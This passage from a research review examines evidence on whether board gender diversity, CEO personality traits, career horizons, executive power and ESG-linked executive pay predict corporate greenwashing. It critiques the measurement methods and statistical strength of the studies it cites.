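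Closer monitoring is the only explanation that directly concerns honesty. The others could make a company cleaner, but they would narrow the gap between its claims and its conduct only if its claims did not also grow.

### A small and fragile reduction in the gap

Eliwa, Aboud and Saleh, in *Board gender diversity and ESG decoupling*, studied 26,176 company-years from 29 countries between 2005 and 2019. They put each company's Refinitiv performance rating and Bloomberg disclosure score on a scale from 1 to 10 and ignored the sign of the difference:

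gap = |performance − disclosure|

A company with 7 for performance and 4 for disclosure has the same gap, 3, as one with 4 for performance and 7 for disclosure. The average gap was 1.8, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

Companies with more women on their boards had smaller gaps, but the difference was tiny. A share of women ten percentage points higher, or one more woman on a board of ten, was associated with a gap 0.02 smaller, about 1% of a standard deviation. Another method gave an estimate seven times as large, still only 9% of a standard deviation. That method assumes that the share of women in a company's industry and in its country's population affects the gap only through the company's own board, which is doubtful.

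The main estimate also depends on how the regression accounts for religion. Eliwa and colleagues controlled for religiosity with an index based on three survey questions. When they replaced the index with either the question about how important religion is to people or the one about whether people consider themselves religious, the link between women directors and the gap was no longer significant. The regression does not give each country its own baseline, so differences between countries may explain much of the result. In Sweden, for example, boards were 30% female and the average gap was 1.3, compared with 3% and 2.4 in Japan.

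Eliwa and colleagues also tested whether women directors make more difference in less religious countries:

coefficient on the share of women = −0.65 + 0.52 × religiosity

This gives coefficients of −0.61 for Sweden, −0.12 for the United States and +0.79 for Malaysia, the most religious country in the sample. The researchers argue that traditional gender roles leave women with less influence on boards in religious countries. That could explain a coefficient close to zero, but not a positive one, which implies larger gaps at companies with more women on their boards. Only 340 of the company-years are from Malaysia, so the positive figure may come from fitting a straight line to countries that differ in many ways.

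Splitting the sample by the direction of the gap casts more doubt on the result. A ten-point higher share of women on the board was associated with a gap 0.045 smaller among companies that disclosed more than their performance justified, but 0.075 larger among those that disclosed less. Eliwa and colleagues write that only the link with greenwashing is significant, but their table shows that both links are.

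In both groups, then, companies with more women had higher performance ratings relative to their disclosure scores. As with independent directors, this may be only because having women on the board counts toward the rating. The difference, 0.045 on a ten-point scale, is small enough for that to explain all of it. By contrast, Ma, Niu and Chang (2026), in *Does Women's Participation Mitigate Greenhushing*, found that more women on boards went with less greenhushing (companies understating their record) in 29 OECD countries between 2002 and 2022.

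### Results in the other direction

Ghitti and colleagues expected large American companies with more women directors to greenwash more. They cite a study that found lower sustainability performance at such companies, apparently because the women sat on too many boards. In Ghitti and colleagues' sample, women made up a fifth of the board on average.

| Measure of greenwashing | Change for ten more points of women, in standard deviations | Significant? |
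|---|---|---|
| Refinitiv score minus Newsweek score | +0.02 | No |
| Refinitiv's deductions for scandals | +0.10 | Yes |
| High Refinitiv score despite environmental penalties (three versions) | +0.01 to +0.03 | No |
| Disagreement between rating agencies | +0.12 | Yes |

All the estimates are positive, but the two significant ones use the weakest measures of greenwashing. A company can lose points for a scandal without having made misleading claims, and agencies can give an honest company different scores. The measures based on actual penalties show no clear link with board gender diversity. The estimate for the gap between the Refinitiv and Newsweek scores turned slightly negative when Ghitti and colleagues controlled for state politics or changes in carbon emissions.

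Qiu found that the link between greenwashing and earnings management was slightly stronger at companies with more women on the board. A greenwashing score one point higher was associated with discretionary accruals, the measure of earnings management, that were larger by 0.16% of assets where 20% of directors were women and by 0.19% where 30% were. This difference just missed significance at the 5% level. A share of women ten percentage points higher was also directly associated with accruals smaller by 0.2% of assets, which outweighs the stronger link at nearly every greenwashing score in the sample. The finding therefore does not show that companies with more women on the board manage earnings more, nor does it show that they greenwash more.

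### Quotas and environmental performance

There is more evidence on how board gender diversity relates to environmental performance than on how it relates to greenwashing. *The Relationship Between Board Diversity and Corporate Environmental Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of 48 articles, found a weak positive link between gender diversity and environmental performance, and the link varied by region. But the positive link may exist because greener companies appoint more women, rather than because women directors improve performance.

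In *Renewable Governance*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two explanations using data on 3,293 companies in 41 countries. In a 2020 draft, they reported that companies with at least one woman on the board had environmental scores 14.7% higher than those with all-male boards. The gap was only 3% to 4% with company fixed effects, according to SDA Bocconi's summary of the research, *Renewable governance*. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from lasting differences between companies.

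Dyck and colleagues found no sign that companies appoint women to repair their image. An environmental controversy did not predict that a company would appoint its first woman director the following year.

The best evidence comes from quotas. In January 2011, France passed a law requiring the boards of large companies to be at least 20% female by 2014 and 40% by 2017. A draft paper compares companies that had to recruit women to their boards with companies that already had some women on theirs.

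| Companies that had to recruit | Comparison group | Extra rise in environmental score |
|---|---|---|
| French boards below 20% female in 2010 that reached 20% by the end of 2012 | French boards already above 20% | 5% to 7% |
| French boards with no women in 2010 | French boards with at least one woman | 12% to 16% |
| All-male boards in seven countries with quotas | Boards in those countries with at least one woman | 6% to 9% |

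The results barely changed when Dyck and colleagues added Germany and the United Kingdom, where investors had pressed companies to appoint women.

The comparison in the top row includes only companies whose boards reached 20% women more than a year before the deadline, so it may select the companies keenest to change. Comparing boards by whether they had any women in 2010 avoids this problem, but companies with all-male boards may have started with lower scores, which would have given them more room to improve. The French groups' scores rose at similar rates before the law, but the graphs cover only two years of that period.

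Ginglinger and Gentet-Raskopf (2023), in *Women Directors and E&S Performance*, compared French companies with similar American ones and with foreign companies listed in Paris that the quota did not cover. After the quota law, French companies' environmental and social scores rose more than those of either group, in ratings from two agencies. The comparison with foreign companies listed in Paris helps rule out causes that affected every company on that exchange, but not other laws that applied only to companies based in France. Dyck and colleagues' comparison of French companies with one another does not have this weakness.

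These studies all use ratings to measure performance. Giroud, in *Discussion of "Renewable Governance"*, points out that companies can game ratings and suggests repeating the tests with carbon emissions or toxic releases. New environmental policies can also raise a rating even if the company pollutes as much as before. The quota studies therefore suggest that women directors likely raise environmental ratings, but they do not show whether companies' claims become more accurate.

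### Values, experience or new faces

Dyck and colleagues favour board renewal as the explanation. In support of this, environmental scores also rose when companies began requiring directors to win a majority of votes, which makes directors of either sex easier to replace. But the link with women directors remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between the women and men in their data, such as age. That result fits a difference in values between women and men better than it fits renewal.

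Giroud suggests a way to test whether board renewal itself helps, or helps only by bringing in younger and female directors who care more about the environment. In the second case, further turnover should stop helping once those directors have replaced the old board; otherwise it should keep helping.

Women directors' experience may also explain the higher scores. Ginglinger and Gentet-Raskopf found that women directors had more experience than men in environmental and social work, such as managing sustainability or sitting on another board's sustainability committee. Scores improved most at companies whose boards had lacked this expertise. After the quota, companies were also more likely to set up a sustainability committee, and women were more likely to chair one. But scores rose even at companies without a committee, so committees don't fully explain the improvement. If experience explains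 it, men with the same background should improve scores just as much.

In *Female Directors and Corporate Environmental Decoupling*, Moreno-Ureba, Reguera-Alvarado and Bravo-Urquiza directly examined the gap between environmental reporting and performance, using 1,645 company-years from the S&P 500 between 2011 and 2021, in industries that do little direct environmental damage. Women directors were associated with a smaller gap, particularly on boards with more ESG experience and longer-serving members. The result for experience agrees with the French evidence. The result for long service counts against renewal, since boards with long-serving members should most need new ones.

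Women directors made no significant difference to greenwashing at companies with more independent boards. This could mean that independent directors were already checking the companies' claims, which would favour the monitoring explanation. It could also mean that the estimate was too imprecise to detect an effect. Companies in these industries have less pollution to hide than oil companies or cement makers, so the findings may not apply to those companies.

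### Whether it takes three women

According to *critical mass theory*, a lone woman on a board is treated as a token and has little influence until others join her. Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who introduced the idea in 1977, put the threshold at about 15% of members, while later researchers put it at three women.

Eliwa and colleagues found that boards with three or more women did not have significantly smaller gaps. The difference was significant only when they allowed the effect to vary with a country's religiosity. In that model, the gap was just 0.09 smaller, or 6% of a standard deviation, in a hypothetical country with a religiosity score of zero.

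The evidence on environmental performance also counts against the idea that women influence a board only when there are at least three of them. In Dyck and colleagues' draft, companies with one woman on the board had environmental scores 11.4% higher than those with none, and companies with two or more had scores 20.6% higher. The draft does not report boards with three or more women separately, so a third woman could still make a further difference.

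Ginglinger and Gentet-Raskopf conclude that their results support the threshold theory, because the early stages of the French quota, when boards passed the supposed threshold, made the most difference. But a steady improvement that tails off as more women join would produce much the same results. Counting women also confuses their influence with board size, since three women make up 38% of a board of eight but only 19% of a board of sixteen. This evidence doesn't justify giving a company extra credit for its third woman director.

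### Using the share of women to judge a company

The share of women on a board should hardly change the estimated probability of greenwashing once an assessor knows the board's expertise, independence and committee structure. In Eliwa and colleagues' main estimate, the gap is only 0.06 (4% of a standard deviation) smaller at a company whose board is 40% female than at one whose board is 10% female. The share is even less informative in countries with a binding quota, where it mostly reflects the law.

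Directors' expertise and committee seats are more useful to an assessor than the share of women on the whole board. Eliwa and colleagues found that having ten percentage points more women on the sustainability committee was associated with a greenwashing gap 0.09 smaller, more than four times their estimate for the whole board, though the plausible range runs from almost zero to 0.17. Directors' biographies usually show whether they have managed environmental work or served on a sustainability committee before, and an assessor should give men and women the same credit for this experience.

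## The chief executive: narcissism, overconfidence, career horizon and tenure

Directors can question a green claim, but the chief executive usually decides whether the company makes it. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?*, estimated that chief executives account for about 30% of the variation in companies' corporate social responsibility (CSR) scores. This estimate covers everything about the person, including beliefs and friendships that no database records, and may include other changes that coincided with a new appointment. The scores measure CSR, not how far a company's claims exceed its conduct.

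The traits that researchers can measure probably explain much less than 30%. *Strategic Leaders and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Wang, Devine and colleagues, 2024) combined 318 samples and found that CSR was more strongly related to board characteristics than to executive characteristics. Board independence and gender diversity are weak predictors of greenwashing, so an executive's personality is unlikely to predict it well.

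### Measuring personality from a distance

Few chief executives of large companies will fill in a personality questionnaire for researchers, who therefore look for signs in public records.

| Trait | Sign | What else it may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | A large photograph in the annual report | The designer's taste, or a good year |
| Narcissism | Frequent mentions in press releases | The company's publicity policy |
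| Narcissism | Saying "I" often in interviews | The interviewer's questions |
| Narcissism | Pay far above that of the second-highest-paid executive | Power over the board |
| Overconfidence | Keeping valuable share options until they are about to expire | Tax, or rules against selling |
| Deceptiveness | Certain kinds of words in letters to shareholders | The style of whoever drafted the letter |
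| Career horizon | Years left until the usual retirement age | Experience, or generation |

Narcissism in this research means an inflated view of oneself combined with a constant need for admiration. Everyone has the trait to some degree, and a high level of it is not the same as the clinical disorder. The four signs in the table come from *It's all about me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007), which combined them into an index for 111 chief executives of computer companies between 1992 and 2004. According to emlyon business school, later researchers have added other signs, such as the length of an executive's official biography and the size of their signature.

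To check the index, Chatterjee and Hambrick gave five financial analysts a short definition of narcissism and asked them to rate 39 of the executives. The ratings correlated with the index at 0.82. But the analysts knew the executives mainly through the same public behaviour that the index counts, so the agreement may only show that both methods capture a public image. Petrenko and colleagues later had raters watch videos of chief executives, and those ratings correlated with the index at only 0.40, which means the two methods share just 16% of their variance.

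The evidence for first-person speech as a sign of narcissism is particularly poor. In *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*, Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015) tested 4,811 people using five measures of narcissism and found a correlation of 0.02 between narcissism and saying "I", "me" or "my", with a plausible range of −0.02 to 0.04. Chief executives could be an exception, but there is no obvious reason they would be.

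The other signs can change with the company's performance. After a profitable year, an executive may get a bigger photograph, more press releases and a larger bonus. The same profits may pay for a new sustainability programme, in which case the index would predict CSR even if personality had no effect.

Results on executive narcissism depend on how it is measured. In a meta-analysis of 124 studies from 2007 to 2025, Honsová and colleagues found that narcissism had weak or negative links with company performance when executives rated themselves, and small positive links when other people rated them. Measures based on public records gave inconsistent results and may reflect something other than narcissism. Two studies of narcissism may therefore have measured different things.

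### Narcissism and the wish for praise

Green initiatives attract awards, interviews and good press. An executive who craves admiration should therefore favour initiatives that outsiders notice, such as a large donation or a bold climate target, over less visible ones, such as replacing the valves in a chemical plant. If a claim earns as much praise as a real improvement, this executive has a strong reason to greenwash.

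However, narcissistic executives crave admiration and so have a lot to lose from public humiliation. They may avoid claims that journalists could disprove, or may want to run the cleanest company in the industry. Like legitimacy theory, the argument predicts greenwashing mainly where the audience cannot tell whether a firm has done what it claims.

*How institutional context affects narcissistic CEOs' CSR activities* (2025) reports that a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found a small positive average link between narcissism and CSR. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a larger meta-analysis of 420 studies, found that companies with more narcissistic chief executives did more CSR and also behaved more irresponsibly.

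These two results don't establish greenwashing, because they may come from different companies. Some narcissistic executives may run generous companies while others run harmful ones. Ozgen and colleagues also found that CSR and irresponsibility tend to go together whoever is in charge, perhaps partly because large companies have more programmes to announce and more sites where something can go wrong.

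*How institutional context affects narcissistic CEOs' CSR activities* offers some support for the idea that narcissistic chief executives adapt their CSR to their audience. It covers 493 chief executives of 148 large companies in 18 countries between 2002 and 2023. In countries that rely more on markets, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, narcissistic executives gave more to charity than their peers but did not make more of the slow, expensive changes that the researchers call strategic CSR. In countries where unions, banks and governments have more say in business, such as France and the Netherlands, they made more of these changes but did not give more to charity. If this is right, narcissistic executives will make substantial changes when doing so impresses people.

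Findings on reporting also differ between countries. *Chief executive officer narcissism, power and sustainable development goals reporting* (Awuah, Elbardan and Yazdifar, 2024) studied 2018–2022 reporting by companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives reported more on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that range from ending poverty to limiting climate change. The link was weaker for older chief executives.

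Awuah and colleagues interpret the reporting as symbolic because it did not improve companies' financial performance. This doesn't follow, since a company can cut its pollution without earning more, or earn more from an empty claim. To show that the reports were symbolic, the researchers would have had to compare them with what the companies did.

*The impact of chief executive officer narcissism* (Kind, Zeppenfeld and Lueg, 2023) examined 57 large and medium-sized listed companies in Germany between 2016 and 2020. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives tended to report less on environmental and governance matters, but narcissism had no significant link with social reporting. The relationship between narcissism and ESG reporting as a whole was U-shaped, with reporting falling as narcissism rose from low to moderate, then increasing again at high levels.

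Each company appears in the sample between four and five times on average, often with the same chief executive, so the 266 company-years are closer to 57 independent cases than to 266. A few very narcissistic executives could have produced the upward half of the U.

A company that reports less may still be greenwashing, because it may have left out the figures that would embarrass its chief executive. Yet publishing little lowers its peer-relative greenwashing score. The German result therefore provides little evidence about whether narcissists' claims are accurate.

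Media praise may affect narcissistic male and female chief executives differently. University of St. Gallen's *Why the same CEO personality trait can have opposite effects* (2026) describes research by Gloor, Walls and two colleagues on 1,778 chief executives of 1,392 listed companies between 2001 and 2015. When the media praised a company's environmental record, narcissistic men then improved its environmental performance, while narcissistic women let it decline. Companies run by less narcissistic women performed best. The researchers' explanation is that women get less recognition than men for the same achievements, so a woman who craves praise gains less from continuing.

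The team supported this with experiments, including one with more than 500 executives, which makes the explanation more credible than a correlation alone would. But few listed companies had female chief executives in those years, so the estimate for narcissistic women depends on a small group. The study also concerns environmental performance rather than claims, and a company whose environmental work slows down will greenwash only if it keeps advertising its old record.

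Two master's theses did measure greenwashing, but found little. *CEO narcissism and CSR decoupling* (2023) compared European companies' internal CSR with their external CSR. It found no link between narcissism and either greenwashing or external CSR, but companies with more narcissistic chief executives did less internal CSR. Doing less internally while showing the same externally should widen the gap between the two, so the thesis may have missed a real difference because its sample was small. It also inferred narcissism from how executives spoke in interviews, and a null result would be expected if speech is a poor sign of narcissism.

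Chowdhury's thesis, *To what extent does the personality trait of CEOs influence greenwashing behaviours* (2026), studied listed American companies between 2007 and 2022. It tested whether CEOs' narcissism, overconfidence and "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism) were linked to greenwashing. Only overconfidence had a significant link.

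Students generally have to submit a thesis whatever it finds, so these two theses give some idea of the null results that may be missing from journals. Neither is strong evidence that personality makes no difference, but they are a reason to discount the published findings somewhat.

### Overconfidence and sincere promises

Malmendier and Tate introduced the most widely used measure of overconfidence, based on share options. An option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $10 and the share trades at $14, the option is 40% "in the money". The executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person would exercise the option and invest the profit elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classify chief executives as overconfident if they keep an option until its last year even though it is at least 40% in the money.

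*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists other reasons for keeping an option. Exercising it later may postpone a tax bill. The executive may have reduced the risk in some other way or may know that the shares are undervalued, or the board may restrict share sales.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the measure with reports from a consulting firm that had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs, for about four hours each. Of these candidates, 67 went on to run public companies, and nine of those counted as overconfident. The interviewers had given these nine lower marks for analytical skill, organisation, listening, openness to criticism and sticking to commitments, which fits what psychologists have found about overconfident people. The nine also got lower marks for staying calm under pressure and moving fast, although Kaplan and colleagues had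 expected higher ones.

The measure therefore has better support than photograph size. However, nine people is a small group, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence directly. The measure may also partly reflect ability, because the nine scored lower on general talent. An executive who is disorganised and bad at keeping commitments could miss a climate target without having been too optimistic about it.

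Tenure also affects the measure. Options often last ten years, so an executive who joined the company three years ago has had little chance to hold one until it expires. CFA Institute (2017), summarising a study of overconfidence and CSR, reports that older, longer-serving and male chief executives were more likely to count as overconfident. The link with long service may arise partly because these executives have had more time to hold options until they expire.

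Overconfidence can produce a misleading promise without any intent to deceive. Suppose a company will meet its climate target only if five separate projects all succeed, and each has an 80% chance:

real chance = 0.8⁵ = 33%

chance as the executive sees it = 0.95⁵ = 77%

An executive who gives each project a 95% chance of success is only slightly too optimistic about any one of them. But when a target depends on many projects all succeeding, the executive will announce it in good faith and the company will probably miss it.

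This kind of error affects forecasts much more than reports of past results. An overconfident executive may promise to halve emissions by 2035 but has no particular reason to misreport last year's emissions. A deceptive executive may do both. Optimism could not explain Volkswagen's test-cheating software, for example.

To judge whether an executive believes a promise, an assessor can check whether the company has funded it, set interim targets and published the results, although even a sincere executive may stop publishing if the results become embarrassing. If a company announces a target but gives it no budget, overconfidence is less likely to explain the promise. The distinction affects the remedy, because better information may correct an overconfident executive but won't stop deliberate deception. It matters less to someone relying on the target, since the company will miss it in either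 case.

Su and Sauerwald (2019), in *CEO overconfidence and CSR decoupling*, studied large American companies in the S&P 500 between 2006 and 2014. They found that companies with overconfident chief executives had a wider gap between the optimistic tone of their CSR reports and their actual social performance. The link was weaker where outside directors had CSR expertise and a financial stake in the company.

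Su and Sauerwald argue that the cause is bias, not opportunism. Their result for directors fits that view but does not rule out deception, because an expert can recognise a lie as well as an honest mistake. Tone is also a problem, because an optimist may write cheerfully about everything. It would help to know whether the CSR reports were more optimistic than the same executives' financial reports.

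Other results on overconfidence conflict. A study summarised by CFA Institute found lower CSR scores at companies with overconfident chief executives, while Bao and Li found better CSR performance at American property investment trusts with such executives. Chowdhury's thesis linked overconfidence to less greenwashing, the opposite of what Chowdhury had predicted. Testing seven unrelated traits gives about a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

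Both findings on the gap could also be correct. Overconfident executives might write more optimistically but publish fewer figures, which would raise a greenwashing score based on tone and lower one based on the amount of disclosure. For now, an assessor has good reason to be more sceptical of an overconfident executive's targets, but not of the company's measured emissions.

### Integrity in letters to shareholders

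Hofmann and Zacherl, in *Greenwashing and CEO integrity*, asked whether deceptive chief executives use social media to distract people from rising emissions. They define integrity as a match between what people say and what they do. Using a company's green claims to measure integrity would be circular, so they looked for signs of deception in the chief executive's annual letter to shareholders instead.

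Earlier research found that deceptive chief executives appeal more often to what everybody knows, use more extremely positive words, and use fewer words about shareholder value and fewer that express anxiety. Hofmann and Zacherl scored each letter on these four markers, giving it a 2 if it fell in the more deceptive half of the sample and a 1 otherwise, for a total between 4 and 8. They called the third of executives with the highest totals deceptive and the third with the lowest truthful, and left out the rest.

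The sample consisted of large and medium-sized listed German companies from 2015 to 2020. A tweet counted as green if it contained at least one of 451 environmental words, such as "renewable" or "climate". The researchers compared the number of green tweets a company posted each month with the percentage change in its carbon emissions that year:

green tweets = a + b × emissions growth + c × truthful + d × (truthful × emissions growth)

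Here "truthful" is 1 for a truthful chief executive and 0 for a deceptive one. The estimate of b was positive, so companies with deceptive chief executives posted more green tweets when their emissions grew faster, almost one more a month for emissions growth one standard deviation higher. The estimate of d was negative and larger in magnitude, so companies with truthful chief executives posted fewer green tweets when their emissions grew faster.

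This is close to a direct test of greenwashing because it compares a company's voluntary publicity with its emissions, without using an ESG rating to measure either. When the researchers gave each company its own baseline, however, the increase in green tweets under deceptive executives was no longer significant, though the difference between the two groups remained. The evidence that the two groups behave differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that deceptive executives tweet to distract people.

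The study has 1,120 company-months, but letters and emissions figures come out only once a year, so it has about 93 company-years of data on them if no months are missing. Emissions grew by 27% on average, but the median company cut its emissions by 2%, so a few companies must have reported very large increases. A merger can cause such an increase and also give a company more to tweet about.

The deception score also has weaknesses. Communications staff often help write shareholder letters and may also run the Twitter account, so a promotional style in both could come from them rather than the chief executive. The score also penalises executives for writing little about shareholder value, which an executive who cares about the climate might do honestly. This penalty is unlikely to explain the main result, because companies with truthful chief executives posted more green tweets on average.

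Investors seemed to react differently to the two groups. When companies with deceptive chief executives posted one standard deviation more green tweets, their shares did 0.2% worse than expected over three days, compared with 0.006% better for companies with truthful chief executives. Hofmann and Zacherl conclude that investors see through deceptive executives, but the link between tweets and returns had disappeared after 30 days. ESG ratings also tended to fall at companies whose deceptive chief executives posted more green tweets, although the difference was only about 5% of a standard deviation.

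An assessor can apply this idea without the word lists by comparing two public records, the company's environmental publicity and its emissions. A rise in both in the same year is a warning sign, whoever runs the company.

### New and departing executives

An executive's career horizon is the time they expect to remain in the job. The simplest measure subtracts their age from a typical retirement age, such as 65. Some researchers compare executives with others in the same industry:

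horizon = (industry's average age − executive's age) + (industry's average tenure − executive's tenure)

In an industry where the average chief executive is 56 and has been in the job for six years, a 60-year-old with nine years' tenure has a horizon of (56 − 60) + (6 − 9) = −7. This measure combines age and tenure, so it can't show which of them matters. Both measures are wrong for a founder who never plans to retire and for a 45-year-old whom the board is about to dismiss.

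An executive who will leave next year has more incentive to make environmental claims than to reduce pollution. Expensive pollution controls reduce this year's profit, and their benefits go to a successor. The successor also has to deal with the consequences if someone exposes a false claim.

The argument applies to almost every chief executive when the promise is distant enough. An executive with a 15% chance of leaving in any year has a 61% chance of still being in charge after three years, 20% after ten and 2% after 24. Hardly anyone who announces a target for 2050, whatever their age, will still be in charge when it falls due. Career horizon should therefore make the most difference for targets due within a few years.

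Yu, Qiu and Qiao (2025), in *Managerial decision horizon and corporate greenwashing*, studied listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021 and found more greenwashing where managers had shorter decision horizons. These companies invested less in the environment, which partly explained the link. The link was stronger at financially constrained companies and weaker where investors visited the company's sites or more executives were women.

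This suggests that the gap widens at least partly because conduct gets worse, not only because executives make new claims. Cabreros, Fuente and Velasco (2024) cite a study by Kang which found that chief executives close to retirement reduce their companies' ESG efforts. *Driving ESG performance*, a study of successions at European companies, cites research showing that executives with short horizons prefer less risky strategies. A cautious executive may cut environmental spending and also avoid bold promises, which would leave the gap unchanged.

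Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu (2025), in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, found that companies innovated least when their chief executives were midway through the range of career horizons, and more when the executives had either a long time or very little time left. Joo and colleagues attribute the increase near the end of a career to a wish for a legacy. A cleaner production process would make a good legacy, but so would a famous pledge, as long as nobody checked whether the company had kept it.

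Fear of dismissal shortens an executive's horizon at any age. Research by Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajšek suggests that this fear may prevent companies from becoming greener, according to a summary published by the finance research network SUERF. An executive under threat needs good results soon, but environmental investment often takes years to pay off. Green announcements are quicker to make, but the research concerns environmental performance and does not show that threatened executives make more of them.

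New chief executives usually have a long career horizon, which should favour real investment, but they have no record in the job and may want to make an impression before any investment can produce results. They can also admit to a firm's poor environmental record more easily than their predecessors could, because they did not create it. Theory therefore does not clearly predict whether they greenwash more.

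Ambition may lead chief executives to disclose more about their companies' social and environmental impact. George Mason University School of Business (2023) describes research by Long Chen and colleagues that links chief executives' career aspirations to this kind of voluntary disclosure. An executive who hopes for a better job has reason to want a reputation for responsibility, but the disclosures may still be accurate.

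The evidence on tenure is no clearer. In Ozgen and colleagues' meta-analysis, companies with longer-serving chief executives did less CSR but also behaved less irresponsibly. This could mean that such companies do less of everything, or that stable companies keep their chief executives and stay out of the news. Neither explanation implies a wider or narrower gap. Hofmann and Zacherl found slightly better changes in environmental ratings under longer-serving executives, but the result was significant only at the 10% level.

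There is some evidence that departing executives neglect environmental work, but hardly any on whether new ones favour quick symbolic actions. A good test would compare a company's claims and emissions before and after a retirement whose date the board had fixed years earlier, so that the date could not be a response to either. In the meantime, a planned departure is a good reason to check whether the budget for existing targets continues into the successor's first years.

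### Power over the board

A powerful chief executive can publish a claim that other managers doubt, or refuse to publish anything. Researchers usually infer power from facts such as whether the chief executive also chairs the board, owns many shares or has held the job for a long time. These measures often miss the extra voting rights that give some founders control.

Awuah and colleagues found that FTSE 100 companies with more powerful chief executives reported less on the Sustainable Development Goals. They suggest that powerful executives see little personal benefit in the goals and can ignore pressure to report on them. As with the German study of narcissism, less reporting could mean either fewer empty claims or more concealment.

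The result also raises a problem for the narcissism index. One of its four signs is the chief executive's pay relative to that of the second-highest-paid executive, which may reflect power. If so, the index mixes two traits that are linked to reporting in opposite directions among large British companies.

*Do CEO power and narcissism increase or reduce the attraction* (Ramon-Llorens, Martínez-Ferrero and García-Meca, 2026) studied Spanish listed companies between 2018 and 2022. Investors committed to responsible investment were less likely to hold green assets in companies with powerful or narcissistic chief executives, but a CSR committee offset some or all of this reluctance. Such a committee reassures investors, but it may not make a company's claims more accurate, because committees seem to do little to reduce greenwashing.

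### Why assessors should not diagnose executives

Few studies of chief executives compare claims with conduct, and no trait has consistent support from more than one of them.

| Trait | Study | Companies | Gap between claims and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | *CEO narcissism and CSR decoupling* | European | No link found |
| Narcissism | Chowdhury | American | No link found |
| Overconfidence | Su and Sauerwald | American | Wider |
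| Overconfidence | Chowdhury | American | Narrower |
| Deceptive language | Hofmann and Zacherl | German | Wider |
| Short horizon | Yu, Qiu and Qiao | Chinese | Wider |

Even a well-established average would not justify a judgement about one person. If the video ratings of narcissism were perfectly accurate, the index would have a correlation of 0.40 with the real trait. If both also followed a bell curve, about a third of the executives who scored one standard deviation above average on the index would be less narcissistic than the average chief executive.

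The index's link with greenwashing is weaker still. If narcissism had a correlation of 0.1 with greenwashing, and the index predicted greenwashing only by measuring narcissism, the index would have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 with greenwashing and explain less than 0.2% of its variation.

Journalists sometimes present these signs as a way to judge individuals. MacLellan (2024), in *5 telltale signs a CEO is a narcissist*, reports on research that looks for them in LinkedIn profiles, and says that chief executives are reputedly three times as likely as other people to score highly for narcissism. A researcher comparing hundreds of profiles can tolerate many errors if they average out, but someone assessing a single company has only one profile, which an assistant may have written.

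An assessor who wrongly labels a chief executive a narcissist may also misread the rest of the evidence, taking an ambitious target as vanity and a modest one as concealment. The label is also unfair to the executive, who has not taken a personality test and cannot easily disprove the claim.

An assessor can record observable facts instead of diagnosing the executive's personality. Useful facts include how many earlier targets the company met under this executive, whether the company's budget pays for its current targets, when the executive plans to leave, and whether they have ever corrected a claim before an outsider forced them to.

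## Executive pay tied to ESG targets

A chief executive's pay is easier to observe than their personality because most listed companies publish how they set it. Many pay plans now include targets for emissions, workplace safety or diversity, partly because large long-term shareholders have pressed for them. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of companies with at least one ESG target in executive pay rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies present these targets as evidence that they are sincere, but the targets are good evidence only if the executive loses a noticeable amount of money when the company misses them.

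### How a target enters a bonus

A chief executive usually gets a salary, an annual bonus and a long-term award, mostly in shares. When the board adds an ESG target to the bonus or the award, it chooses a weight (the share of the payment that depends on the target), a metric (what the company will measure) and a threshold (the result below which that part pays nothing). It also decides whether a formula will turn the result into money or whether the directors will use their judgement at the end of the year. With a formula, the calculation is:

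bonus = target bonus × (weight of A × payout on A + weight of B × payout on B + …)

The payout on each metric is 100% when the company exactly meets the target, and often higher when it exceeds the target. A *binding* pay metric has its weight and formula fixed in advance, while a *discretionary* one leaves at least part of the decision to the board.

*Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, Schmid and Wang, 2024), *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) and work by Cohen and colleagues describe the plans below.

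| Company | Metric | Weight | How the result becomes money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xcel Energy, 2021 | Cut in carbon dioxide since 2005 | 30% of long-term incentive | Formula: a 55% cut pays the full $1.89 million |
| Astec Industries, 2021 | Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 15% of annual bonus | Formula: the target is fewer than 1.26 |
| Schneider Electric, 2020 | Four outside ESG ratings and indices | 25% of long-term incentive | Formula: a fixed scale for each |
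| Microsoft, 2022 | Culture, diversity and sustainability | 10% of annual bonus | Board's judgement |
| Apple, 2021 | Company values, including diversity | Up to 10% more or less annual bonus | Board's judgement, including no change at all |

Microsoft's board decided that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had greatly exceeded its expectations and paid him 165% of the amount set aside, about $1.24 million. The board cited higher shares of Asian, Hispanic and Black employees, although no group's share had risen by more than one percentage point. Outsiders cannot check whether Nadella deserved the money.

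Schneider Electric's long-term pay plan is binding, but it rewards executives for ratings rather than conduct. One part pays out in full if the company leads its sector in the Dow Jones sustainability index. Volkswagen would have met that condition a week before the EPA accused it of cheating, because it led its sector in the index at the time. A binding formula is therefore useful only if it uses a good metric. Plans that use ESG ratings are rare in the United States, where Michaely and colleagues found ESG scores in fewer than 1% of the pay schemes with environmental or social targets.

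### What a missed target costs

Suppose a chief executive has target pay of $10 million, split roughly as it is at the average S&P 500 company: $1 million in salary, $1.8 million in annual bonus and $7.2 million in long-term awards. Profit determines 60% of the bonus and an emissions target determines 3%. The emissions part pays the full amount if emissions fall by 10%, half if they fall by 5%, and nothing if they fall by less.

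| What happens | Pay lost | Share of total pay |
|---|---|---|
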